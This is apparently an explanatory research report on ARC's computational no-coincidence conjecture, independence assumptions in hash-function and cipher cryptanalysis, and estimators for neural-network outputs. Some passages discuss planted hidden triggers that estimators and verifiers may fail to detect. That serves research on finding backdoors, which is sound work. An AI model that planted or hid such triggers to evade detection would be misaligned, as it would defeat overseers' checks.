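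Gowers conjectured that sufficiently deep circuits of random gates are pseudorandom. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) write in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* that the conjecture remains wide open, and that a proof would imply that one-way functions exist and that P ≠ NP. They also refuted the quantum counterpart of the four-wise conjecture, using steps that act on at most two quantum bits. They suggest that k may have to grow with the number of bits before k-wise independence is good evidence of pseudorandomness.

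He and O'Donnell showed that some reversible circuits are pseudorandom if one-way functions exist. Their proof adapts a standard method of building ciphers from pseudorandom functions, and it doesn't establish whether circuits made of uniformly random gates are pseudorandom.

ARC justified treating random circuits as random shuffles by citing their expected pseudorandomness, but that justification is weaker than it was in early 2025. This does not undermine the no-coincidence conjecture itself, because the conjecture requires P to be rare, and pairwise independence is enough for that.

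### Why the verifier may make mistakes

A verifier that never accepted a circuit violating P would settle a famous question in complexity theory. To show this, ARC starts with any circuit D that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. It then defines a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1,

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, NOT z) if D(x) = 0.

If the input ends in n zeros, then z is all zeros. In that case, the output also ends in n zeros when D(x) = 1, which violates P, and ends in n ones when D(x) = 0. P(C′) is therefore true exactly when D outputs 0 on every x, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" instead of "unsatisfiable".

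Deciding whether a circuit D is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest problems in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short, easily checked proof. Here, that proof is an input on which D outputs 1. NP is the class in which every "yes" has such a proof. If the verifier never made a mistake, its advice for C′ would be a short proof that D is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this, and so does ARC. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same function is just as hard.

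The 99% condition is easier to meet because the verifier may be wrong about circuits that don't look random. Hilton compares this to a very long string of random bits, where one can be confident that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits are zeros, although some strings fall outside this range. Similarly, a verifier could start by accepting every circuit with an unusual mix of gates, without checking whether P holds.

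The verifier probably cannot avoid some mistakes. ARC describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent structure. The first n bits no longer matter, so only 2^n different cases could violate P, each with a 2^-n chance. As with the all-zero SHA-256 digest, the chance that all of them miss is about 1/e, so about 37% of these circuits satisfy P. The verifier has to accept all of those, and if it cannot distinguish them from the other 63%, it has to accept the others too. The advice that the first n bits are untouched raises the estimated probability from e^(−2^n) to 37%, and whether a particular circuit satisfies P is then a matter of chance. The verifier is allowed these mistakes because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits alone.

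*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines whether a verifier with a 1% error rate would lead to a better one. Suppose the verifier V wrongly accepts some circuits. Because these mistakes have short proofs, an algorithm can convert any circuit C into a circuit C₂ that violates the property P exactly when V has wrongly accepted C. If C satisfies P, then so does C₂, and some advice makes V accept each of them. A stricter verifier can therefore require advice for both, so it accepts a circuit C that violates P only if V wrongly accepts both C and C₂.

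If the second check always catches at least a fraction δ of the remaining mistakes, m rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to (1 − δ)^m × 1%. With δ = 10%, reaching one in a million takes 88 rounds. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* assumes that such a δ exists, but Hilton saw no clear reason why it should. Each round can also raise the running time to a higher power. If the conversion takes time proportional to the 1.1th power of the circuit's size, 88 rounds multiply the exponent by about 4,400.

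The time needed to reduce the error rate affects the conjecture's credibility. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if halving the error rate took little enough time, a polynomial-time verifier could eliminate every mistake. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC thinks is false. ARC therefore has to hope that the time needed grows too fast for a polynomial-time verifier to do this.

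### Obfuscated circuits and random formulas

Some obvious candidates for a counterexample come from cryptography. For example, someone could take a simple circuit that satisfies P, such as one that flips every bit, and obfuscate it until nobody can tell what it does.

This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the original circuit and the random choices used to obfuscate it can serve as the advice, as with other scrambled programs. The advice is short enough if the obfuscator runs in polynomial time. The verifier then only has to check that the original satisfies P.

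A tougher test is an obfuscator whose output is a random-looking reversible circuit. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes one proposed by Canetti, Chamon, Mucciolo and Ruckenstein. Their method replaces each gate with a scrambled equivalent, using random-looking circuits that have no overall effect, and then scrambles the boundaries between neighboring pieces. Its security depends on an unproved assumption about pseudorandomness. They also propose obfuscating random circuits through a long series of small changes that preserve what the circuit does. The advice could then be a complete log of these changes. Each change affects only a small part of the circuit, so the verifier could confirm one step at a time that the circuit's behavior stays the same.

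A second candidate is built without anyone knowing why P holds. Take a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 10n clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three randomly chosen variables to have its specified value, and a solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. Let D check whether x is a solution, and build C′ from D as before. P(C′) is true exactly when the formula has no solution.

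A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^(10n) ≈ 0.526^n.

For n = 100 this is about 10^-28, so the formula almost certainly has no solution. But nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that such formulas have no solution. If short proofs don't exist, a verifier that required one would reject circuits that satisfy P.

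ARC's verifier can accept without a proof. The advice can identify the formula inside the circuit, and the verifier can then count the clauses and calculate 0.526^n. Given how many clauses the formula has, its lack of solutions is not an outrageous coincidence.

The same verifier would accept a formula with a planted solution, where the author first picked a secret assignment and then chose 10n clauses that this assignment satisfies. The expected number of solutions would still come out as 0.526^n, but P would be false, and the author would know an input that violates it. Such circuits make up a negligible share of random circuits, so the conjecture allows the verifier to wrongly accept them. The verifier therefore cannot be used to rule out a hidden trigger.

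The verifier could even accept every circuit of the form C′ without looking at D, because random circuits almost never have that form. It would then accept a formula with only 3n clauses, where the expected number of solutions is about 1.34^n and P is probably false. Directly embedding a hard logic problem therefore can't refute the conjecture. But the verifier could also satisfy the conjecture by detecting that a circuit isn't random, without establishing why P holds. ARC acknowledges that the advice might not describe structure in any natural sense. It considers the conjecture more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for them.

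### What a counterexample would need

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every verifier either fails to accept some circuit that satisfies P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. The circuits that defeat these verifiers cannot all share a feature that fewer than 1% of random circuits have and that short advice can demonstrate, because a verifier could then accept every circuit with that feature.

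Circuits proposed as counterexamples to the conjecture would also fail to refute it if someone proved that they satisfy P. Suppose someone publishes an efficient algorithm that turns random bits into circuits, and proves that every circuit it produces satisfies P. The advice for any of these circuits could consist of that proof and the random bits used to generate the circuit. Adding a proof checker to a verifier introduces no new mistakes, because a valid proof guarantees that the circuit satisfies P. ARC agreed with a commenter who made a similar argument, but replied that it covers only explicit examples. A refutation could still show that each verifier misses some circuit without identifying which one.

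Disproving the conjecture would be difficult. If NP equals coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists and the conjecture is true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a disproof would therefore establish that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. The post nevertheless leans toward the view that the conjecture is false, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists agree.

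ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit satisfies P by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

Small circuits could provide some evidence about the conjecture. Checking P directly takes 2^(2n) runs of the circuit, which is about a million for n = 10 and a trillion for n = 20. Finding a circuit that satisfies P with no apparent structure would mean little at n = 10, because many such circuits should exist by chance. At n = 20 it would be a serious problem for ARC, because none should. Such a circuit would be hard to find, since random search is hopeless and deliberate construction tends to provide an explanation of why P holds.

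One reader of ARC's post objected to the informal principle. The reader pointed out that some mathematical patterns hold for an enormously long time before they break, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two never happened together. Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the verifier only has to separate circuits that might satisfy P from random ones.

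The reader answered that any system of heuristic arguments should have blind spots, like Gödel's unprovable statements in systems of proof. Suppose someone could build a circuit that satisfies P exactly when the verifier has no advice for accepting it. No verifier could judge this circuit correctly, because accepting it would make P false and rejecting it would make P true. ARC's verifier is allowed to accept it incorrectly. This solution works for any such circuits that are rare and recognizable, but it doesn't show that every blind spot is of this kind.

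The same reader also argued that most mathematical facts are arbitrary. A simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no better explanation than that this is what happens when it runs. Hilton agrees that such facts need no reason. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of some property, about ten of them should have it. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too unlikely for the number of possibilities to explain. At n = 20, P is improbable enough to qualify even after counting every circuit of the suggested size.

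ARC cares about the answer because a trained neural network predicts its training data far better than random networks do, which would also be an outrageous coincidence in a random network. ARC's belief that this success has an explanation rests on the same intuition as the conjecture. If the conjecture is false for reasons beyond a flaw in its wording, ARC says it may lose faith in explaining networks this way and change its research direction.

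### A version for wide neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace the random circuits. Each unit in such a network applies an activation function to its weighted sum. They found that a very wide network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. The tanh function meets both conditions, as does a ReLU shifted down by about 0.4, but with an ordinary ReLU the outputs remain correlated. Their calculation uses an approximation that drops small corrections, and it leaves a dependence of order 1/n in a network of width n, whereas the dependence in reversible circuits can be exponentially small. They propose a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs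 and n outputs, in which P is the property that none of the 2^n possible ±1 inputs produces an output that is negative in every coordinate. This property isn't rare as stated. Each input has a 2^-n chance of an all-negative output, so if the outputs were independent, P would hold for about 37% of random networks, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 coordinates to be negative would reduce the chance that P holds to about e^(−2^(n/2)) under the same assumption. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

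## How independence assumptions have fared in the analysis of real hash functions

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns huge circuits drawn at random, so evidence on it is scarce. There is much more evidence on circuits that people designed to look random. Since at least 1990, cryptanalysts have estimated probabilities in ciphers and hash functions by assuming independence, and later work has checked many of their estimates.

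### Following a difference through the rounds

The usual method is differential analysis, which Biham and Shamir used in 1990 to attack shortened versions of the cipher DES. The analyst takes two inputs that differ in certain bits and asks how likely their outputs are to differ in certain other bits. For a hash function, the most useful output difference is zero, because the two inputs then have the same digest, which is called a collision.

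Ciphers and hash functions repeat a simple scrambling operation over many rounds. Nobody can try every pair of inputs, so analysts write down a characteristic, which lists the difference between the computations on two inputs after each round. It is usually easy to calculate the probability that one round turns a given difference into the next when the round's input is random. Analysts multiply these probabilities to estimate the probability of the whole characteristic, which assumes that the rounds are independent.

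A two-round example shows how multiplying the probabilities of separate rounds can go wrong. Suppose two inputs differ in a bit x and share a random bit y. The first round computes x AND y, so the difference survives only if y is 1, which has probability 1/2. The second round ANDs the result with y XOR k, where k is a fixed key bit. Taken alone, this round also preserves the difference with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4. But the same y decides both rounds. If k is 0, the difference survives both rounds whenever y is 1, so the true probability is 1/2. If k is 1, the two rounds require opposite values of y, so the true probability is 0. The estimate of 1/4 is the average over the two keys, but it isn't the true probability for either one.

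Real ciphers can behave the same way. *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model* (Beyne and Rijmen, 2022) explains that multiplying the round probabilities gives the right average over all keys for an idealized cipher with independent random keys in each round. But an attacker faces one fixed key, so analysts usually also assume that the probability under each key is close to the average.

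That assumption fails for DES. In Biham and Shamir's characteristic, the difference passes through three lookup tables in every second round, with probabilities of 14/64, 8/64 and 10/64. Their product is about 1/234. This happens six times in 13 rounds, so the estimated probability is about one in 160 trillion. But DES copies one bit into two of the three tables, much as x₂ fed both clauses in ARC's small circuit. The true probability for each of these rounds is either 1.6 or 0.4 times the product, depending on whether two key bits differ. Over all six rounds, the true probability is about 17 times the estimate for one key in 64, and about 1/244 of the estimate for another one in 64.

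The average probability over keys is still right, but it understates the attacker's workload. For a given key, the expected number of pairs an attacker has to try is the reciprocal of the probability for that key. Averaged over all keys, this is about 15 times the reciprocal of the average probability.

### Characteristics that cannot occur

A hash function has no key to average over, so each differential characteristic has a single true probability. That probability can be zero even when multiplying the probabilities of the characteristic's steps gives a nonzero value.

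Mendel, Nad and Schläffer (2011), in *Finding SHA-2 Characteristics*, built the first automatic tool for finding complex characteristics in SHA-256, and discovered that most of them were impossible. One of their examples requires four bits, here called a, b, c and d, to satisfy a = b, c = d, a = c and b ≠ d. Each condition holds half the time for random bits, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/16. But the first three conditions make all four bits equal, so the fourth can't hold. Any three of the conditions are independent, so statistics of order three or lower can't detect the conflict, just as they can't detect the relationship between the parities y₁ and y₂. Mendel and colleagues report that loops of more than ten such conditions are common in SHA-256.

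They tried several ways of detecting the conflicts. Conditions that relate two bits are linear equations, so a program can quickly check whether they have a common solution. This check removed many impossible characteristics, but most of those that passed were impossible too. Slower checks on individual bits and small groups of bits did not produce a valid characteristic either. They succeeded by having the program look for two actual messages while it was still building the characteristic, and adjust the characteristic whenever it reached a contradiction. This gave collisions for 27 of SHA-256's 64 steps, up from the previous record of 24. The pair of messages proves that the characteristic's probability isn't zero, but doesn't provide a corrected estimate of it.

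Carries in addition cause similar problems. Adding 1 to the binary number 0111 gives 1000, which changes all four bits: the first from 0 to 1 and the other three from 1 to 0. An analysis that lets each bit change in either direction independently allows combinations that no addition can produce. Leurent (2012), in *Analysis of Differential Attacks in ARX Constructions*, added constraints that link neighboring bits. A program using these constraints found contradictions in published attacks on Skein and BLAKE, two finalists in the SHA-3 competition. Leurent wrote that in designs built from additions, rotations and XORs, the assumption of independence is "very often false".

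Even a function's designers can make this mistake. In *Automatic Verification of Differential Characteristics*, Liu, Isobe and Meier (2020) proved that a 12-round characteristic in the design document for Gimli, a scrambling function used for hashing and encryption, cannot occur. The same was true of a characteristic that other researchers had used in a collision attack on six rounds. Earlier models had tracked only differences, but Liu and colleagues also tracked bit values. If one input of an AND gate differs and the output differs too, the other input must be 1, but a later round may require that bit to be 0. With these requirements in their model, they could search directly for characteristics that do occur, and they found a pair of colliding inputs for six rounds in the easier setting where the attacker may choose part of the starting state.

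### Correcting the product term by term

Beyne and Rijmen derived an exact formula for the probability of a characteristic:

P = (product of the round probabilities) + (sum of correction terms).

Each correction term follows the parity of some set of bits through the rounds, alongside the difference. Its size is a product of correlations, one for each round, and its sign can depend on key bits or constants. In the two-round example, the only correction has size 1/4 and comes from the shared bit y. The formula gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when k is 0, and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 when k is 1. For DES, the product in each round with a difference is 1,120/64³, and one correction adds or subtracts 672/64³.

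The corrections extend the product much as cumulants extend mean propagation. There are again too many terms to add up, because a 256-bit state has 2^256 possible parities after every round. The analyst has to find the few large corrections, which play the same role as an estimator's advice.

Ankele and Kölbl encrypted 2^30 random pairs with the cipher Speck-64 under each of 10,000 keys and counted how many ended with a particular difference. The product predicts about 512 pairs per key, but the counts formed two separate clusters. Beyne and Rijmen explained most of the variation with one correction, a quarter of the size of the product, whose sign depends on whether two key bits are equal. With this correction, the prediction is about 640 pairs for half the keys and 384 for the other half. Beyne and Rijmen later corrected their formula for modular addition, which their Speck calculations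 rely on, so their Speck figures without experimental support call for more caution.

Researchers had proposed collision and forgery attacks on ten rounds of KNOT, a candidate for a US standard for small devices, using a differential with an estimated probability of 5 × 2^-56. Beyne and Rijmen checked 50 of the characteristics that contribute to it, including the most likely ones, and found that dependence between rounds makes them all impossible with KNOT's actual constants, which blocks the attacks. With certain other constants, the probability would have been about 64 times the estimate, making the attacks easier.

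Accounting for the dependence can sometimes repair an attack. For one of the main characteristics in an 18-round attack on the cipher RECTANGLE, the true probability is zero for half of the keys and about twice the estimate for the rest. The published attack was therefore no better than trying every key. Beyne and Rijmen modified it to target only the keys for which the probability is nonzero, where it is slightly faster than trying every key.

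The product is sometimes accurate. Boura, Derbez and Germon (2025), in *Extending the Quasidifferential Framework*, adapted the method to ciphers with larger lookup tables, and for the AES characteristics they examined, the corrected average probabilities matched the usual estimates. The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample, because search programs select characteristics with high products, which favors overestimates, and analysts have most reason to check the estimates an attack depends on. *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* argues that when an analyst adds up many characteristics with the same input and output differences, the gap between one key and the average can be even larger than for a single characteristic, and harder to anticipate.

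### How far attacks on SHA-256 have reached

If SHA-256's digests behaved like independent random strings, finding a collision would take about 2^128 hashes, because 2^128 digests form about 2^255 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^-256. An attack that needs much less work must be using structure in the function.

Cryptanalysts look for such structure in versions of SHA-256 that stop before the 64th step.

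| Date | Most steps with a practical collision attack | Most steps with any collision attack faster than 2^128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 24 |
| 2011 | 27 | 27 |
| 2013 | 28 | 31 |
| December 2024 | 31 | 31 |
| June 2026 | 35 | 38 |

Li (2025) lists the practical milestones from 2011 to 2024. The last is the 31-step collision in *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which came more than a decade after the first theoretical attack on 31 steps.

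Three papers in the first half of 2026 then went well beyond 31 steps. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated part of the work that people had done by hand. It also modeled more accurately the conditions that SHA-256's Boolean functions place on individual bits. Earlier models handled these conditions imprecisely and could miss good characteristics, so errors about dependence had led researchers to overlook real attacks as well as to pursue impossible ones. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps.

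The 38-step attack comes from *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It would take about 2^104.3 operations, some 14 million times fewer than 2^128 but still far too many to carry out. The same paper reduces the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1 operations, few enough that someone could find an actual collision. In these attacks, the attacker chooses messages that satisfy many of the characteristic's conditions and relies on chance for the rest. At 39 steps, the remaining conditions are too unlikely to be met by chance for the method to work on SHA-256, although it works on the related function SHA-512.

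Catching contradictions early also helps general-purpose software. Nejati, Bright and a colleague (2024) added such checks to a solver for logic problems, which raised the number of SHA-256 steps it could handle from 28 to 38. Their version of the problem is easier than finding a true collision because it lets the attacker change the starting value, which SHA-256 fixes.

None of these attacks shows that a shortened SHA-256 has biased output on random messages. The colliding messages satisfy a long list of conditions that a random message would almost never meet. An estimate of 1/2 for the average of an output bit could still be accurate, even though the same presumption of independence would lead to a large overestimate of the work needed to find a collision.

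### A coincidence that came from search

A striking pattern in SHA-256's output can arise without structure in the function. *Computational Records with Aging Hardware* (Bouam, Bouillaguet and colleagues, 2021) presents three strings whose SHA-256 digests XOR to zero in the first 128 of their 256 bits. Three arbitrary strings would do this with probability 2^-128.

Bouam and colleagues found the strings by brute force. They collected three lists, each with 2^32 digests that begin with 32 zero bits. For any triple with one digest from each list, the first 32 bits XOR to zero, and the next 96 do so with probability 2^-96. The lists contain 2^96 such triples, so about one should succeed. The chance of at least one success was about 63%, by the same calculation as for the all-zero digest. Two second-hand bitcoin-mining machines took seven months to build the lists, and a supercomputer with 65,536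 cores then found the triple in four days. The whole project took about 2^67.6 evaluations of SHA-256's inner function.

The default estimate correctly predicted how much searching this coincidence would take, so the coincidence needs no further explanation. The 31-step collision does need one, because finding two messages whose hashes match in all 256 bits would take about 2^128 evaluations by brute force, more than a billion billion times as many as Bouam and colleagues performed. Even someone who saw only the two messages could conclude that the shortened function has exploitable structure.

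### How long structure can stay hidden

SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has published a collision attack on the full function that beats brute force. Part of the reason is its safety margin of 26 steps beyond the reach of the best attack. Other hash functions have been broken at full strength, including MD5, which dates from 1992 and was first broken in 2005. A practical collision for SHA-1 followed in 2017. It took work equivalent to about 2^63.1 hashes, compared with roughly 2^80 for brute force on its 160-bit digests. Independence was the natural default assumption for both functions until someone found structure that violated it. The absence of an attack on full SHA-256 doesn't prove that it has no such structure.

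AI systems now help search for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme being considered as a US standard. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, the attack exploits a previously unknown symmetry in the scheme's lattice. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, and that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the standards process the next day. The model also made an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though it remains impractical. Neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function, but specialists had examined HAWK closely and missed the symmetry.

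A thorough search for structure can take decades. SHA-256's inner function performs only 2,168 operations on 32-bit words, yet after a quarter of a century of study, researchers were still finding better attacks on shortened versions in 2026. A large neural network has billions of weights, and no published design explains them. But SHA-256's designers tried to eliminate useful relationships between its parts, whereas training creates them because they improve a network's predictions. Independence is therefore a less plausible default for a trained network than for a hash function, but the relationships that violate it may be easier to find.

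## Experiments with estimators on random and trained networks

Experiments could show whether an estimator can handle such relationships in a neural network, but nearly all experiments so far use random weights, and the few trained networks are small. No experiment described here tests a mechanistic estimator on a network with a planted parity, hash function or hidden trigger. The results mostly show how well the method works on networks with no special structure.

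### Wide networks with random weights

In the main study, Wu and colleagues ran cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons with 2 to 12 hidden layers and 4 to 256 units per layer. They drew every weight independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, where n is the width. Most networks used ReLU activations, but tanh and GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, gave similar results. The estimator took one network's weights and predicted that network's average outputs over random Gaussian inputs. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs.

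At width 256 and with two hidden layers, the most compact versions of the method had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to order four. Using sample inputs spread more evenly than random ones improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of ten.

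These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method looks less impressive when measured by running time, because a small fraction of its operations takes up most of that time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

They also proved that the advantage grows with the width n. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², while the compact method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they believe the result extends to others, including ReLU. It also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n², an accuracy that sampling would need roughly 65,000 runs to reach at width 256.

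The theorem bounds the error averaged over random weights, so the error can still be large for a few networks. For example, the average squared error can be 1/65,000 even if the estimate is off by a full unit for one network in 65,000. Networks whose random weights happen to compute a hash function are far rarer than that. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the error for weights that someone chose.

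### Why random weights favor the method

In a wide random network, high-order cumulants are small. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the n values in the layer below, with weights of about 1/√n. Suppose for simplicity that those n values are independent. The joint cumulant of k different units is then a sum of n terms, one for each value below. Each term contains a product of k weights, so its size is about n^(−k/2). The weights have random signs, so the terms largely cancel, and their sum is only about √n times as large as a single term:

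√n × n^(−k/2) = n^(−(k−1)/2).

For n = 256, this gives about 1/16 for the covariance of two units, 1/256 for a third-order cumulant and 1/4,096 for a fourth-order one. If the estimator stops at order K, the first cumulants it omits are about n^(−K/2). Squaring this gives 1/n^K, the error rate that Wu and colleagues proved.

Cumulants that include the same unit more than once can be larger, because squared weights are positive and don't cancel. Wu and colleagues treat these cumulants separately. When they tested their method without this separate treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

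A network designed to compute a parity puts large weights on a few chosen values instead of averaging over many, so its high-order cumulants can stay large.

The method's errors also grow with depth, since every layer adds to them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the squared error divided by the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required accuracy is very high.

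### Rare outputs and small trained networks

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3. With the same compute as order-three propagation, a sampler could run the network 5,695 times, so sampling was of little use for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Order-three propagation had a typical relative error under 30% even at probabilities 100 times smaller, about two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about two in 100 million.

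These events are rare because a nearly Gaussian sum is seldom far from its average, and an estimator that models the shape of the distribution can extrapolate into its tail. A planted trigger, by contrast, is rare because the input must match a specific string, and the network's usual range of values may not indicate that the string exists.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu (not the lead author of the main study) and Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare next word. Importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to cause the event and corrects for the bias, beat a method that treats two parts of the model's final activations as independent. Both methods beat plain sampling.

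An estimator can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples to estimate the student's error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random. They also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used covariance propagation to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. In both cases the estimator helped train the network it was estimating, so these experiments don't show how well it would work on a network trained in the usual way.

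### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest in estimating random networks. Each entry was a program that received a ReLU network's weights and had to predict the average activation of every unit over Gaussian inputs. The score was the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the allowed compute used, so lower was better. The rules set a minimum for this fraction, at first 50% and later 10%, to stop inaccurate programs from winning by using very little compute.

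The Alignment Research Center (ARC) let contestants in its White-Box Estimation Challenge use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The organizers changed the networks between rounds. The figures for the first two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), and those for the third from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

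| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Budget per network (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs.

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. It made this assessment while still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on new networks. The final rankings depend on such re-evaluations, so public leaderboard scores are provisional.

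*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), in which a contestant collected public scores, reports that plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10^-7. Team Puffi's entry, one of the strongest with a published explanation, scored 9.1 × 10^-8. It ran the network on 66,048 evenly spread inputs, arranged in opposite pairs, then adjusted the result using a cumulant calculation for the early layers. The team also entered a purely mechanistic estimator, which had 77% less error than order-three cumulant propagation in the team's own tests but scored 1.65 × 10^-6, about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling.

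The mechanistic entry did worse than plain sampling at 32 layers, even though these networks had random weights and no adversary, and so should have been among the easier cases. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since better mechanistic methods may exist.

The wider networks of Phase 2 reversed the order, at least on the public leaderboard. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* a score of 5.4 × 10^-9 for an estimator based on third-order cumulants and about 1.2 × 10^-6 for pure sampling, more than 200 times worse. The conjecture about depth would predict a large change like this, because the ratio of layers to width fell by a factor of eight between the phases. That would reduce the error of order-three propagation by a factor of about 8³, or 512, while the error of 65,000 samples, relative to the variance, would stay the same.

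One of 504aldo's improvements shows how orderly random networks are. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants properly would have used nearly the whole budget, so 504aldo approximated most of the important ones by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer. This roughly halved the error on the leaderboard. The shortcut would fail on the four factors of the earlier parity example, because all their covariances are zero. It would estimate their fourth-order cumulant as zero, when the true value is 1.

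A good score can come from regularities that only random networks have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a separate prize for the algorithm that most improved its understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC said it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

Even the 32-layer networks were unlike hash functions. Dunbar and Aaronson found that the outputs of a wide random network with ordinary ReLUs remain correlated across different inputs, whereas a hash function is meant to give unrelated outputs even for inputs that differ by one bit.

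### When someone chooses the second layer

Extending estimators from random weights to chosen ones is difficult even in simple settings. ARC reports a mechanistic method that competes with sampling at estimating what fraction of directions lie on the positive side of every plane in a random set of planes through the origin. The method considers one plane at a time and keeps a low-degree polynomial that approximates the answer so far. Variants estimate what share of assignments satisfy a random Boolean formula. ARC has no general solution for planes chosen by a training process.

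It has made more progress on networks with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ units and a single output. The first layer's weights are random, but the second layer's can take any values, including the worst case or those that gradient descent finds. As mentioned earlier, the largest cumulants of such networks need not be the low-order ones, so plain cumulant propagation can fail.

For example, let f be the weighted sum that enters the output unit. If the hidden layer is wide enough and has a suitable activation function, some choice of second-layer weights makes f very close to x₁x₂x₃, the product of three of the Gaussian inputs. This product is a continuous version of three-bit parity. It has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth-order cumulant is 24 and its sixth-order cumulant is 3,000.

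An estimator that stops at order two treats f as Gaussian, so it estimates the probability that f exceeds 10 as about 8 × 10^-24. The true probability is more than 1 in 70,000. f exceeds 10 whenever all three inputs have absolute values of at least 2.16 and an even number of them are negative. That event alone has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^-5. Tracking a few more orders does not make the omitted terms small, because the cumulants keep growing.

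ARC's solution is to write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials and describe it by their coefficients instead. Hermite polynomials are polynomials in the inputs, chosen to be uncorrelated with one another when the inputs are Gaussian. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, which is a table with d dimensions and n₀^d entries. Every cumulant of f is then an infinite sum of products of these tensors. For x₁x₂x₃, the tensors contain only one distinct nonzero coefficient, which determines all the cumulants.

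The estimator receives the coefficient tensors as advice, which can be about as long as the list of n₁ second-layer weights. According to ARC, this leaves enough room for all the tensors the estimator needs if it only has to match a sampler with fewer than n₁ runs. ARC believes that when gradient descent trains the second layer, another process could learn the tensors in parallel.

The estimator still has to add up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it needs faster ways to multiply the tensors and a way to recognize terms too small to matter. In 2025, ARC described substantial but incomplete progress on this and published no accuracy measurements. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

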